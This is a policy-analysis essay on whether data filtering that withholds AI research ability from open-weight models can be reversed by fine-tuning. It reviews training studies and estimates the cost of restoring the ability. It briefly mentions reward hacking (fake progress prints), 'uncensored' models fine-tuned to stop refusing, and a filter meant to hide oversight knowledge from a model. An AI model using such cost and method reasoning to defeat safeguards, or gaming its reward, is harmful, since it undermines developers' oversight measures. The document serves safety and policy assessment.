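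## Training open models in machine learning research skill

Papers leave out most of the decisions behind an experiment, so a model has to learn research skill mainly through practice. Machine learning suits automated practice because its experiments are programs that usually produce numerical results. Since 2025, several groups have trained open-weight models on machine learning tasks this way, mostly with reinforcement learning.

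### How a model practises

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. One task is to identify a plant's species from its leaves.

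In each round of training, the open model receives the task description and writes a plan and a complete program. A frozen copy of it adds print statements that mark the program's progress. An isolated computer runs the program, which loads the data, trains a small model on it and saves predictions for the test examples. A grader compares the predictions with the right answers, and the score is the reward. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the open model's weights so that programs with higher rewards than expected become more likely. Yang and colleagues did this with 128 programs at a time until the rewards stopped rising.

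Most programs the model writes early in training crash before they reach the grader. These get a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each stage they complete, so a program that imports its libraries, loads the data and then fails gets −9.8. Without this partial credit, it would get the same reward as a program that failed immediately, and the model couldn't learn from the difference. A frozen copy of the model adds the print statements that report each completed stage, because the model in training could otherwise learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

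Experiments also take different amounts of time, which distorts the training. In a period T, the number of results from program x is about

n(x) = π(x) × T ÷ Δt(x),

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes x and Δt(x) is its running time. If two programs are equally likely but one takes a second and the other 100 seconds, the fast one produces 100 times as many updates. On one text task, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored better. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels the Δt(x).

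Training took one to three days per task on eight A100s (an older data-centre GPU), or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. The best of 128 programs from the trained model scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Claude had 24 hours to work on each task but had not been trained on it. The small model scored higher on nine of the 12 tasks, including one where Claude produced no valid submission.

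However, Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task and used the same grader for the reward and the final result. Their experiment shows how much practice improves a model on a task it has already attempted thousands of times, whereas a researcher mostly faces new tasks.

### Transfer to new tasks

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained one model on nine tasks and tested it on ten others. They started by having an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, work through the nine tasks and record 10,000 attempts. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes, so collecting them took as much as 5,000 hours of running time. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate these recordings. It then practised with reinforcement learning, but only one step at a time. Training put it in the middle of a recorded attempt, let it choose the next action, and ran the result.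 For a successful change to the code, the reward was

(score after − score before) ÷ (best human score − starting score).

Errors earned −1, and harmless actions that changed no code earned 0.

On the ten new tasks, the trained model improved the starting program's score by 15.9% on average, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B chat model in a similar setup. But two tasks accounted for almost four-fifths of the total improvement, and the median improvement was under 2%. Training on a wider variety of tasks seemed to help. The average improvement on the new tasks was about 3% after reinforcement learning on three tasks, 6% after six, and 16% after nine.

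Rewards can also come from grading research plans without carrying them out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They used a language model to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of it also received the requirements and graded each plan by the share it met. A model can learn from a copy of itself in this way because grading a plan against a checklist is easier than writing one.

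Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the model's plans for 100 new goals from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

| | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Practice material | 12 Kaggle tasks, one model for each | 9 tasks, one model for all | 6,872 research goals from papers |
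| Training | Reinforcement learning on the program's score | Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single steps | Reinforcement learning on graded plans |
| Hardware | 8 A100s for 1–3 days per task | 8 A100s | Two A100 servers, 100 updates |
| Result | 22% better than prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | Average improvement on new tasks of 15.9%, up from 1.6% | Experts preferred its plans 70% of the time |

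More recent work reduces the labour of building practice tasks. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) cites MLE-Dojo, a set of interactive environments for machine learning engineering. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates its environments automatically. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from recorded attempts in these environments, and their scores on MLGym, a separate benchmark of research tasks, rose by 4.4% and 4.0%. The gains were 3.0% and 3.2% when Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, produced the recordings, so a fine-tuner can get most of the benefit without access to a closed model.

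*ML-AutoResearch* also includes a task much closer to AI development than most Kaggle competitions. The models read the training script of a small language model and chose its settings. The tuned models found better settings on their first attempt and improved the small model's text prediction by 5% over the baselines.

### Practice on top of knowledge

All of these models had already been trained on text about machine learning. Qwen's developers did not filter out papers, library documentation or Kaggle discussions, so the training runs show what it takes to add practice to existing knowledge. A filtered model would start with less knowledge, and reinforcement learning might not work on it at first.

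Yang and colleagues chose their 12 tasks because the untrained model could already produce at least one valid solution in a batch of 128 attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of being valid, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸.

This is about 72% when p is 1%, but only 12% when p is 0.1%. For a filtered model that can write ordinary Python but has never seen a machine learning library, p could easily be 0.1% or lower. Partial credit would help the model past the early stages. Even so, one of the runs on a plant disease task never produced a valid solution.

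The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues did. When they skipped imitation, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B improved by 13% on the training tasks, but its programs for the new tasks were 12% worse than the starting ones. Imitation alone produced almost no average improvement on the new tasks. A filtered model would probably need imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and might first need training on some of the missing documentation.

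Training a model to imitate research plans can also make its own plans worse, even as it gets better at predicting the text it is trained on. Goel and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on model-written summaries of the plans in published papers. Its loss on other such summaries fell from 1.98 to 1.13, but the share of requirements its own plans satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. Its plans copied the style of the summaries, sometimes down to the first word, and began to miss instructions stated in the research goal. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of goals raised the share to 29.7%. A fine-tuner who measured only loss on machine learning text could therefore conclude that a filtered model had recovered while it was getting worse at planning research.

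Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may only elicit planning ability that the model already had. This is plausible because their 100 updates used less than one full pass through the research goals. If they are right, the small amount of training is weak evidence of how much a model without the ability would need.

### A model that had never read about computers

Models trained only on old text come closer to real ignorance. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Several other groups have built similar models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some with cut-offs as early as 1875, and talkie is the largest on its list. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie's developers also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture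 and amount of compute.

Electronic computers didn't exist in 1930, so talkie's training data should contain nothing about programming. When Levine and colleagues put a few example Python functions in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each test problem, it solved a small number, far fewer than the web-trained models did. All of its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

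In May 2026, the developer ricdomolm reported in *talkie-1930-coder* that they had taught talkie to program by fine-tuning it on 100,000 recordings of AI agents working on software tasks. Over five runs, it solved an average of 20 of 446 problems (4.5%) from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in Python projects. The web-trained twin, fine-tuned in the same way, solved an average of about 26 (5.8%) over three runs, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*. Individual runs ranged from 16 to 23 problems for the old-text model and from 23 to 31 for the twin, so chance could explain some or all of the difference.

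The fine-tuning ran for 2,016 steps on eight A100s, with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If each GPU processed one full sequence per step, the run used about 1.06 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training on that many tokens takes 82 exaFLOP, which is 0.4% of the compute for talkie's pretraining but several times the compute for one of the *Deep Ignorance* retraining runs.

Talkie, which was pretrained on almost no text about computers, nearly matched its twin, which was pretrained on the modern web. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can learn a missing field late, because the twin was also poor at programming. In Olmedo's *mini-coder* (2025), a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 4.0% on SWE-bench Verified before training on similar recordings and 26.8% afterwards. Olmedo used different recordings and the standard version of the test, so the figures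 aren't directly comparable, but the gap is big enough to suggest that pretraining data affects how much a model gains from this kind of training. Talkie and its twin may have scored alike because neither had the background to benefit much.

Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so some later documents got past its date filter, and a few may have mentioned computers. But it also lacks ninety years of science and mathematics that a model filtered only for machine learning would keep. A more informative experiment would give talkie and its twin the practice tasks from *ML-AutoResearch*, preferably after a much longer pretraining run.

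### What a filter leaves in place

AI research draws heavily on programming, mathematics, statistics and general reasoning, which a developer would want to keep in the model. Filtering might therefore remove little of the model's research ability, and the general skills it keeps might make what was removed quick to relearn.

One of Yang and colleagues' tasks illustrates the overlap. The model had to write a program that predicts which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. During training, it proposed comparing the answers' lengths, then their word counts and average word lengths. These ideas need no knowledge of machine learning, only some sense of what people like in an answer. Turning the measurements into a prediction requires a machine learning method, but a model that can program could use one by following a few pages of library documentation in its prompt.

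Planning skill also carries over between fields. Goel and colleagues trained one copy of their model on medical papers alone, and its plans for machine learning goals improved by 15%. The original model satisfied 31.7% of the requirements on computer science goals from recent preprints. Training on machine learning papers raised this to 35.7%, and training on medical papers to 35.1%. Papers in medicine, psychology or physics describe control groups, competing explanations and fair comparisons just as well as machine learning papers do, and no filter aimed at machine learning would remove them.

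But the model that improved after medical training had already learned about machine learning. The medical training may have taught it to write more thorough plans using what it had already learned. A filtered model could become equally thorough and still propose a test of the wrong thing. The comparison also used AI graders that checked plans against a list, which rewards thoroughness.

The experiments on programming languages show that a filter can remove a lot of skill. The model trained without Rust wrote far fewer working Rust programs than the unfiltered one, even though both were trained on plenty of code in other languages. A model trained without machine learning material would probably suffer a similar loss at first, especially with specialised libraries and large training runs.

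The same experiments do support the claim that a model can quickly relearn a skill closely related to those it still has. Retraining closed most of the gap in Rust and nearly all of it in Lisp. Routine machine learning engineering is similar, because writing a data loader or a training loop is ordinary programming with unfamiliar functions. A few thousand examples probably cover most of what is new.

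Fine-tuning is less likely to restore knowledge of specific findings this easily. Skill in statistics isn't enough to identify which of five published optimisers failed on large language models. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford University doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) describes learning new knowledge from small, specialised collections of text as "highly data-inefficient". Yang proposes having a language model rewrite the collection in many different ways, then training on the expanded version. This needs more compute but no new sources.

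A developer could respond to entanglement by widening the filter to cover statistics, numerical programming and the mathematics behind both. The filter might have to remove even more than Talkie's developers did, since they excluded almost everything written about computers and fine-tuning still brought the model close to its twin. Few people would want a model with gaps that large, so the developer might have little reason to release it.

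### Whether judgement is slow to restore

The best argument that filtering could have a lasting effect is that research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, may be slow to restore. People usually develop it over years of seeing ideas succeed and fail. An engineer can check within minutes whether a program runs, but may wait weeks to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If models need similar experience, a fine-tuner can't provide it quickly, no matter how many papers are available.

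Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested part of this judgement in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked models which idea had performed better on most of the benchmarks. GPT-4.1, a closed model, got 51.9% right with a paper search tool. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77% right on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after its training data ended.

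Six thousand examples is very little training for a skill that supposedly takes years to learn. But the same fine-tuning worked less well on the older GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.1, raising its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-3.5 is the closest thing in the study to a filtered model, because its training data ended in September 2021 and so missed several years of AI research. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it had both stronger general reasoning and more recent knowledge, but two models are too few to show how much each contributed. If knowledge was the main reason, a fine-tuner would have to train a filtered model on a lot of the missing research before the 6,000 examples helped much.

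The result also shows how a filter could remove something that ordinary tests don't detect. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was not much better at this task than GPT-3.5, despite its additional training data. A developer who compared a filtered and an unfiltered model before fine-tuning them might conclude that the filter had not affected research judgement, because the difference would appear only afterwards.

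The 77% may not be a good measure of research taste. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answering more consistently. Accuracy was also lower on unpublished projects, at 63.6%, which suggests that the model partly relied on patterns specific to published papers. Wen and colleagues checked for several such patterns, including a preference for newer or longer ideas, and found little effect.

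Human experts did no better than chance on a harder set of 45 pairs. Groups of five researchers, voting on ideas in their own areas, were right 48.9% of the time, while the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven questions, but it casts doubt on the view that long practice produces reliable judgement. The task was to choose between two written summaries in nine minutes. Either experience helps less than researchers think, or it helps with things this task leaves out, such as noticing weeks into a project that the original question was a bad one.

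*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, ranking research ideas. Its evidence comes from natural language processing, and it doesn't test whether the rankings lead to better research. It suggests that this narrow skill doesn't require a large model or years of experience, at least for models trained on the field's literature.

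Goel and colleagues' experiment gives more support to the sceptics. Experts found the trained model's plans sounder and more complete, but judged them less feasible in almost two-thirds of comparisons and found more unnecessary steps in them. Knowing what to leave out is a large part of research taste, and training made the model worse at it. The frozen grader judged cost and effort poorly, so it rewarded elaborate plans. After about 120 updates, its scores kept rising while scores from a stronger model stopped improving.

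*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid slow feedback. It trains a model to propose AI experiments and uses a second, frozen model to predict how much each proposal would help, so most of the experiments don't have to be run. The frozen model bases its predictions on records of experiments that were run. Each prediction takes one call to a language model, while the real experiment requires a full training run.

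This makes practice much faster, but the frozen model needs the judgement that the other model is supposed to learn, so a filtered model would be a bad choice. The fine-tuner would have to use an unfiltered model or pay for enough real experiments to correct the predictions. Otherwise, training could reward whatever the frozen model overrates, as it did with the elaborate plans.

If research judgement is slow to restore, how much that protects a released model also depends on who is using it. Goel and colleagues designed their system for researchers who choose the goal and edit the plan before acting on it. An experienced team could supply its own judgement and use the model for programming, reading and running experiments, which the training studies suggest are easier to restore. An inexperienced user would also need the model to make the decisions, and no published training run shows how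 long it takes to teach a model that skill from scratch.

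## An estimate of the compute, data and labour needed

Restoring AI research ability to a filtered model would require training it on the missing papers and code and having it practise research. The cost of training on the text is fairly easy to estimate, since the compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. The cost of practice is much less certain because it depends on how many experiments the model runs and how long each one takes. There is also the cost of the labour needed to collect the data and run the training.

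### Checking the arithmetic against a real run

*Deep Ignorance* reports how long its retraining took, so that run can be used to test the 6 × N × D rule. For the full 305 million tokens, the rule gives 12.6 exaFLOP. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 34% of that peak, the share that Maiwald and colleagues assume, it performs 1.21 exaFLOP an hour. The run would then take about 10 hours on one H100 and cost $42 at $4 an hour. That is $3.30 per exaFLOP, the rate used for the dollar figures below unless another is given.

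EleutherAI reports that its attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. If that covers all four runs, each took 8.5 GPU-hours on average. The $50 estimate by Maiwald and colleagues allows 10 hours for a run that updates every parameter, so it agrees with the rule on the hours and differs mainly in the hourly price. The agreement is reassuring because one estimate comes from counting operations and the other from a clock. (If the 17 hours were for each run, the price would be about $170.)

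At these rates, even the strongest protection in *DETER* costs almost nothing to undo. For the model with 1.03 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers costs a fifth of a cent after ordinary filtering and about 4 cents after suppression. The same twentyfold increase would turn a $50,000 bill into $1 million, but the experiments stopped at about a billion parameters, so they don't show whether it would hold for larger models.

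### Reading with a large model

The largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the N in the rule is the number of active parameters, those that process any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same dimensions, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is only an example of size here, since nothing suggests that its developer filtered out machine learning.

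| Text about machine learning | 32 billion active parameters | 104 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens | 576 exaFLOP, $1,900 | 1,872 exaFLOP, $6,200 |
| 30 billion tokens | 5,760 exaFLOP, $19,000 | 18,720 exaFLOP, $62,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 19,200 exaFLOP, $63,000 | 62,400 exaFLOP, $206,000 |

The amounts of text are assumptions. Three billion tokens would be 300,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. That is longer than the biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*, which averaged about 6,200 tokens, because machine learning papers often have long appendices. The 100 billion tokens are meant to cover papers, public code, library documentation, tutorials and forum threads. The amount of code is the most uncertain, because repositories contain many near-copies of the same scripts and a fine-tuner would have to decide how many to keep.

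The protein experiments offer a rough check on the assumed range. The largest model recovered after training on 0.25% to 0.42% as many tokens as in pretraining. *Kimi K2* reports a pretraining total of 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same share would be 39 to 65 billion, which is within the range. That share depends on the subject and on the length of pretraining, so for machine learning it could easily be several times too high or too low.

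GPU prices are easier to find. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, everything in the table would cost about a quarter less. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which has since been updated, lists hourly prices from $1.49 to $6.98. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 prices in early 2026.

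Newer chips don't necessarily make the work cheaper. The B300, which has much more memory than the H100, cost $10.85 an hour in late November, 3.7 times the price of an H100. It is roughly two and a half times as fast at the same precision, so work that takes an H100 one hour would cost about $4.30 on a B300. This means $4 is still a reasonable figure for a model that needs a lot of memory.

### What the rule leaves out

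The rule counts only active parameters, but the GPUs have to hold every parameter. Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For 2.8 trillion parameters this comes to about 45 terabytes, which would fill 560 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

A cluster of that size would process 3 billion tokens in under three hours at the assumed speed. The need for memory therefore adds little to the compute, but it forces the fine-tuner to rent a large cluster, which costs about $54,000 a day whether or not it is being used. A day spent looking for a bug would cost nearly nine times as much as processing the tokens.

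LoRA needs far less memory because the original weights stay fixed and can remain in a compressed 4-bit form. They would then take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single server with eight B300s. LoRA also skips the gradients for the fixed weights, which saves about a third of the compute. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) cites research in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the added parameters could hold the information in the dataset. But Huynh considers LoRA unsuitable for continued pretraining on a lot of new text, which restoring a whole field would probably require.

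Large models also tend to use GPUs less efficiently, and mixture-of-experts models spend extra time sending tokens between experts on different GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues call their 34% utilization figure conservative because Meta measured 38% to 43% when it trained the Llama 3 models, but those models don't have this overhead because every parameter processes every token.

Commercial prices suggest that the difference may be large. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service fine-tunes open models with LoRA and charges by the token. According to Huynh, who writes for a competing company that rents out GPUs, Tinker's price for training Kimi K2.6 is $4.84 per million tokens from July 2026. If that model also has 32 billion active parameters, the rule gives $0.63, so Tinker charges almost eight times as much. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, it charges less than three times what the rule gives.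 Both prices include a profit margin and the cost of idle GPUs, so they don't measure efficiency directly. The estimate below assumes that training a very large model runs at half the efficiency in the rule.

Mixing in an equal amount of general text to protect the model's other abilities would double the number of tokens. A fine-tuner would also need trial runs, mostly on smaller models, and some of the large runs would fail. If these trial and failed runs add 50% to the cost, the three corrections multiply the original estimate by 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. This raises the cost of training on 30 billion tokens of machine learning text from $62,000 to $371,000.

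The fine-tuner may also need to repeat some of the original developer's training. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K3.1 Pro for coding, financial research, long tasks and other skills, and extended training on text could weaken those skills. The fine-tuner can't repeat Moonshot's training exactly, but could have the original model answer a wide range of prompts and train the altered model to imitate the answers. Training on a billion tokens of these answers would cost about $2,100 at the basic rate, plus the cost of generating them.

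The software company Cursor turned Kimi K2.5, an open model that also has about a trillion parameters, into a specialised programming model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued pretraining on mostly code, trained the model to handle longer texts, fine-tuned it briefly on selected tasks and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. A well-funded company can therefore update all the weights of an open model this large, even if it did not build the model.

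Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining helps with later reinforcement learning. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards. This seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that a model's research plans got worse as its loss on model-written plans fell, but their model was only learning to imitate plans, while Cursor measured the result after reinforcement learning. For a filtered model, the cheaper continued pretraining may well reduce the amount of expensive reinforcement learning needed.

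### The price of practice

If the model makes 50,000 attempts at machine learning tasks, and running the code for each attempt takes one GPU-hour, the experiments cost $200,000 at $4 per GPU-hour.

This is probably too much for simple tasks. The 10,000 attempts that Liu and colleagues recorded would have cost $20,000 if each had needed a whole H100 for the full half-hour. Yang and colleagues' training runs cost $250 to $750 per Kaggle task at the $1.30 an hour that Huynh quotes for an A100. Imitation can be cheaper still. Fine-tuning talkie on recordings of software tasks cost about $270, not counting the cost of making the recordings.

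Experiments that resemble the development of language models take longer. Pretraining a model the size of the smallest in *DETER* takes about 1.3 H100-hours, and pretraining one the size of the largest takes about 105. Fifty thousand attempts at the larger size would cost $21 million. A fine-tuner would presumably try most ideas on small models, as researchers do, but some things can only be learned from longer runs, such as how to deal with a loss that jumps after 20,000 steps.

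Running and training the model also costs money. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, 50,000 attempts produce 5 billion. By the usual rules of thumb, generating and training on that many tokens requires 4,160 exaFLOP for a model with 104 billion active parameters, which would cost $14,000. The real figure would be higher, because GPUs are much less efficient when generating text one token at a time. At Tinker's posted prices for Kimi K2.6, generating and training on 5 billion tokens would cost about $52,000. Scaling that up to 104 billion active parameters gives $168,000. The middle estimate below uses $90,000, roughly halfway between $14,000 and $168,000.

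Practice also requires many different tasks. Cursor never trained on the same programming task twice. A fine-tuner who followed that policy and made 16 attempts at each task would need about 3,100 tasks, and MLE-bench has only 75. If an engineer needed a day to build each task, the work would take about 150 person-months and cost $3.7 million at an assumed $25,000 per month. The estimate assumes that the fine-tuner instead generates tasks automatically, as in *ML-AutoResearch*. This would avoid most of the work, though somebody would still have to check that a model couldn't earn a high score by cheating.

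A company can spend far more than this on practice if it wants the best possible model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, Cursor's next model, went into Cursor's own training. If the other 15% roughly equals the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2, then by the usual rule Cursor's training took 17 million exaFLOP, worth some $56 million. But Cursor was trying to make the open model better at programming than it had ever been, while someone undoing a filter only has to match an unfiltered model.

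### Adding up the bill

The three cases below are for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as given by its developer. The GPU speed and price come from Maiwald and colleagues. The amounts of text, practice and labour are assumptions, as are the corrections for general text, efficiency and failed runs. The low case assumes good efficiency and no failed runs, so its only correction is to double the reading cost to cover the general text.

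| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning text | 3 billion tokens | 30 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Correction to the basic cost | 2 times | 6 times | 6 times |
| Cost of reading | $12,000 | $371,000 | $1.24 million |
| Attempts at research tasks | 5,000 of half a GPU-hour | 50,000 of one GPU-hour | 50,000 of ten GPU-hours |
| Cost of practice, including the model's own computation | $11,000 | $290,000 | $2.17 million |
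| Labour at $25,000 a month | 4 person-months, $100,000 | 24 person-months, $600,000 | 54 person-months, $1.35 million |
| Total | about $120,000 | about $1.3 million | about $4.8 million |

Recovery is not guaranteed in any of these cases. The true cost could also fall below this range if general programming skill and a few papers in the prompt made up for most of what the filter removed, or above it if research judgement needed years of long experiments.

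Each row of the next table changes only one input to the middle case, to show which assumption affects the estimate most.

| Input | Range | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per attempt | 0.5 to 10 | $1.2 million to $3.1 million |
| Machine learning text | 3 to 100 billion tokens | $0.9 million to $2.1 million |
| Labour | 4 to 54 person-months | $0.8 million to $2.0 million |
| Price of an H100-hour | $1.49 to $6.98 | $0.8 million to $1.8 million |
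| Active parameters | 32 to 104 billion | $0.9 million to $1.3 million |

The total depends most on the length of the practice experiments, which is also among the hardest inputs to estimate. If the average attempt took 105 GPU-hours, as pretraining a billion-parameter model does, the total would be about $22 million. The size of the released model affects the total less, because the practice experiments train other, smaller models and cost the same regardless of the size of the model running them.

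Labour makes up about four-fifths of the cost in the low case, so cheaper GPUs would hardly reduce the total, but AI agents that do the engineering might. Moonshot AI reports that its open model Kimi K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve small language models by training them, compared with 41.4 for the closed model Claude Fable 5. Open models can therefore already do some of a fine-tuner's work, though running a job on hundreds of GPUs is much harder than anything in that test.

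### Who has the data and the skill

The estimate depends on the fine-tuner being able to get the missing text, which is much easier in machine learning than in hazardous biology. Most machine learning papers are public, but people must apply for access to the collection of biology papers that EleutherAI used for retraining.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous biological data, and one of their results supports this. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at those families. Knowledge of the remaining families didn't make up for the missing ones, so restricting data on a few dangerous viruses could be useful even if everything else stayed public. Access to published machine learning research can't be controlled in this way, because so many people already have copies.

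Developers keep some of their research secret, including details of how they train their best models. A fine-tuner doesn't need those secrets to undo a filter if the unfiltered model would have learned only from public text. Any private research tasks that the developer would have used in reinforcement learning are harder to replace. A fine-tuner would have to build a substitute, and the estimated cost of practice assumes that automatic tools can build one.

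Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people who might want to undo a biological filter may not know how to fine-tune a language model. People who want a model for AI research are much more likely to know, since training models is a large part of the work. Beginners can pay for a service such as Tinker. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that Tinker coordinates the GPUs while its users control the training algorithm. But Tinker supports only LoRA and a limited list of models, so it wouldn't help with full retraining of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

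Many machine learning researchers have the skill to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning one with 2.8 trillion requires engineers who can keep hundreds of GPUs working together for days, and far fewer people have done this than have fine-tuned a small model on one GPU. A graduate student with the relevant papers and a large grant might still be unable to do it, while a company like Cursor already employs people who can.

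## Does releasing the weights make withholding pointless?

Whether filtering is wasted on an open-weight model depends largely on how long it takes to restore what the filter withheld and on which other models people can already download. There is a simple argument that it is wasted, and most of its steps are roughly right. The developer can never take the weights back. Restoring AI research ability costs much less than training a new model, and only one group has to do it, because that group can give the result to everyone else. On this argument, the developer would have made its model worse at programming and statistics for no benefit.

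### Release is permanent

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could fine-tune these open-weight models, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights that nobody can withdraw them after release.

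The developer of a closed model can switch it off for everyone, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

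Khawam thinks export controls can still work on open-weight models if they target the right chokepoints. For AI research, computing power is an obvious candidate. Running the experiments a model designs requires GPUs, so a restored copy is of little use to someone without them.

### Cheap recovery, possibly incomplete

Restoring a filtered model is cheap compared with pretraining one. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour. Under the middle assumptions of the earlier estimate, the GPU time to restore a filtered model of that size would cost about $220,000, less than 3% as much, though labour would add a good deal more.

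Fine-tuning may not fully restore the ability, however. The filtered biology models were still behind after 305 million tokens, and research judgement may be slower to restore than facts or coding. Someone could spend the money and end up with a model that writes good training code but knows few of the field's findings and chooses poor experiments. These gaps would matter less to an experienced team than to a beginner.

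### One restored copy for everyone

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. A copy with its AI research ability restored could spread the same way, and then only one group would have to pay for the retraining.

Websites that host models could take down restored copies. This would matter most for very large models. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a server that rents for almost $90 an hour, so most people would rather use a copy that someone else runs. But a host needs a reason to remove a model. It has a good one if the model helps people build weapons, whereas a copy trained on public machine learning papers looks much like any other fine-tuned model. The developer's licence could forbid such training,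 but OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets people modify and redistribute it.

Some of the restoration might be accidental. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for harmless abilities, such as general science, can produce dangerous ones as a by-product. A company that trained a filtered model to help its data scientists would likewise restore part of the model's AI research ability. But a company that had spent a million dollars on this training might well prefer to sell access to the model and keep the new weights private.

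Defenders of filtering also point out that most users never retrain a model. This is a good argument when the worry is an amateur trying to build a weapon, but it is weaker for AI research, where the likely users routinely fine-tune models.

The reply is much stronger if the worry is what the model itself might do. The LessWrong proposal, for example, was meant to keep a model from knowing about its own training and oversight. Most people who run an open model have no interest in restoring that knowledge, so most copies would stay filtered even if restoration were free. A model with a search tool could still look the material up.

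### What a delay is worth

The middle estimate includes 24 person-months of labour, or four months for a team of six. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a filter takes another four months to undo, abilities that first appear in closed models will take about twice as long to reach open ones.

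The delay would probably be shorter for later releases, because a team that has restored one model can reuse its cleaned text, practice tasks and training scripts on the next.

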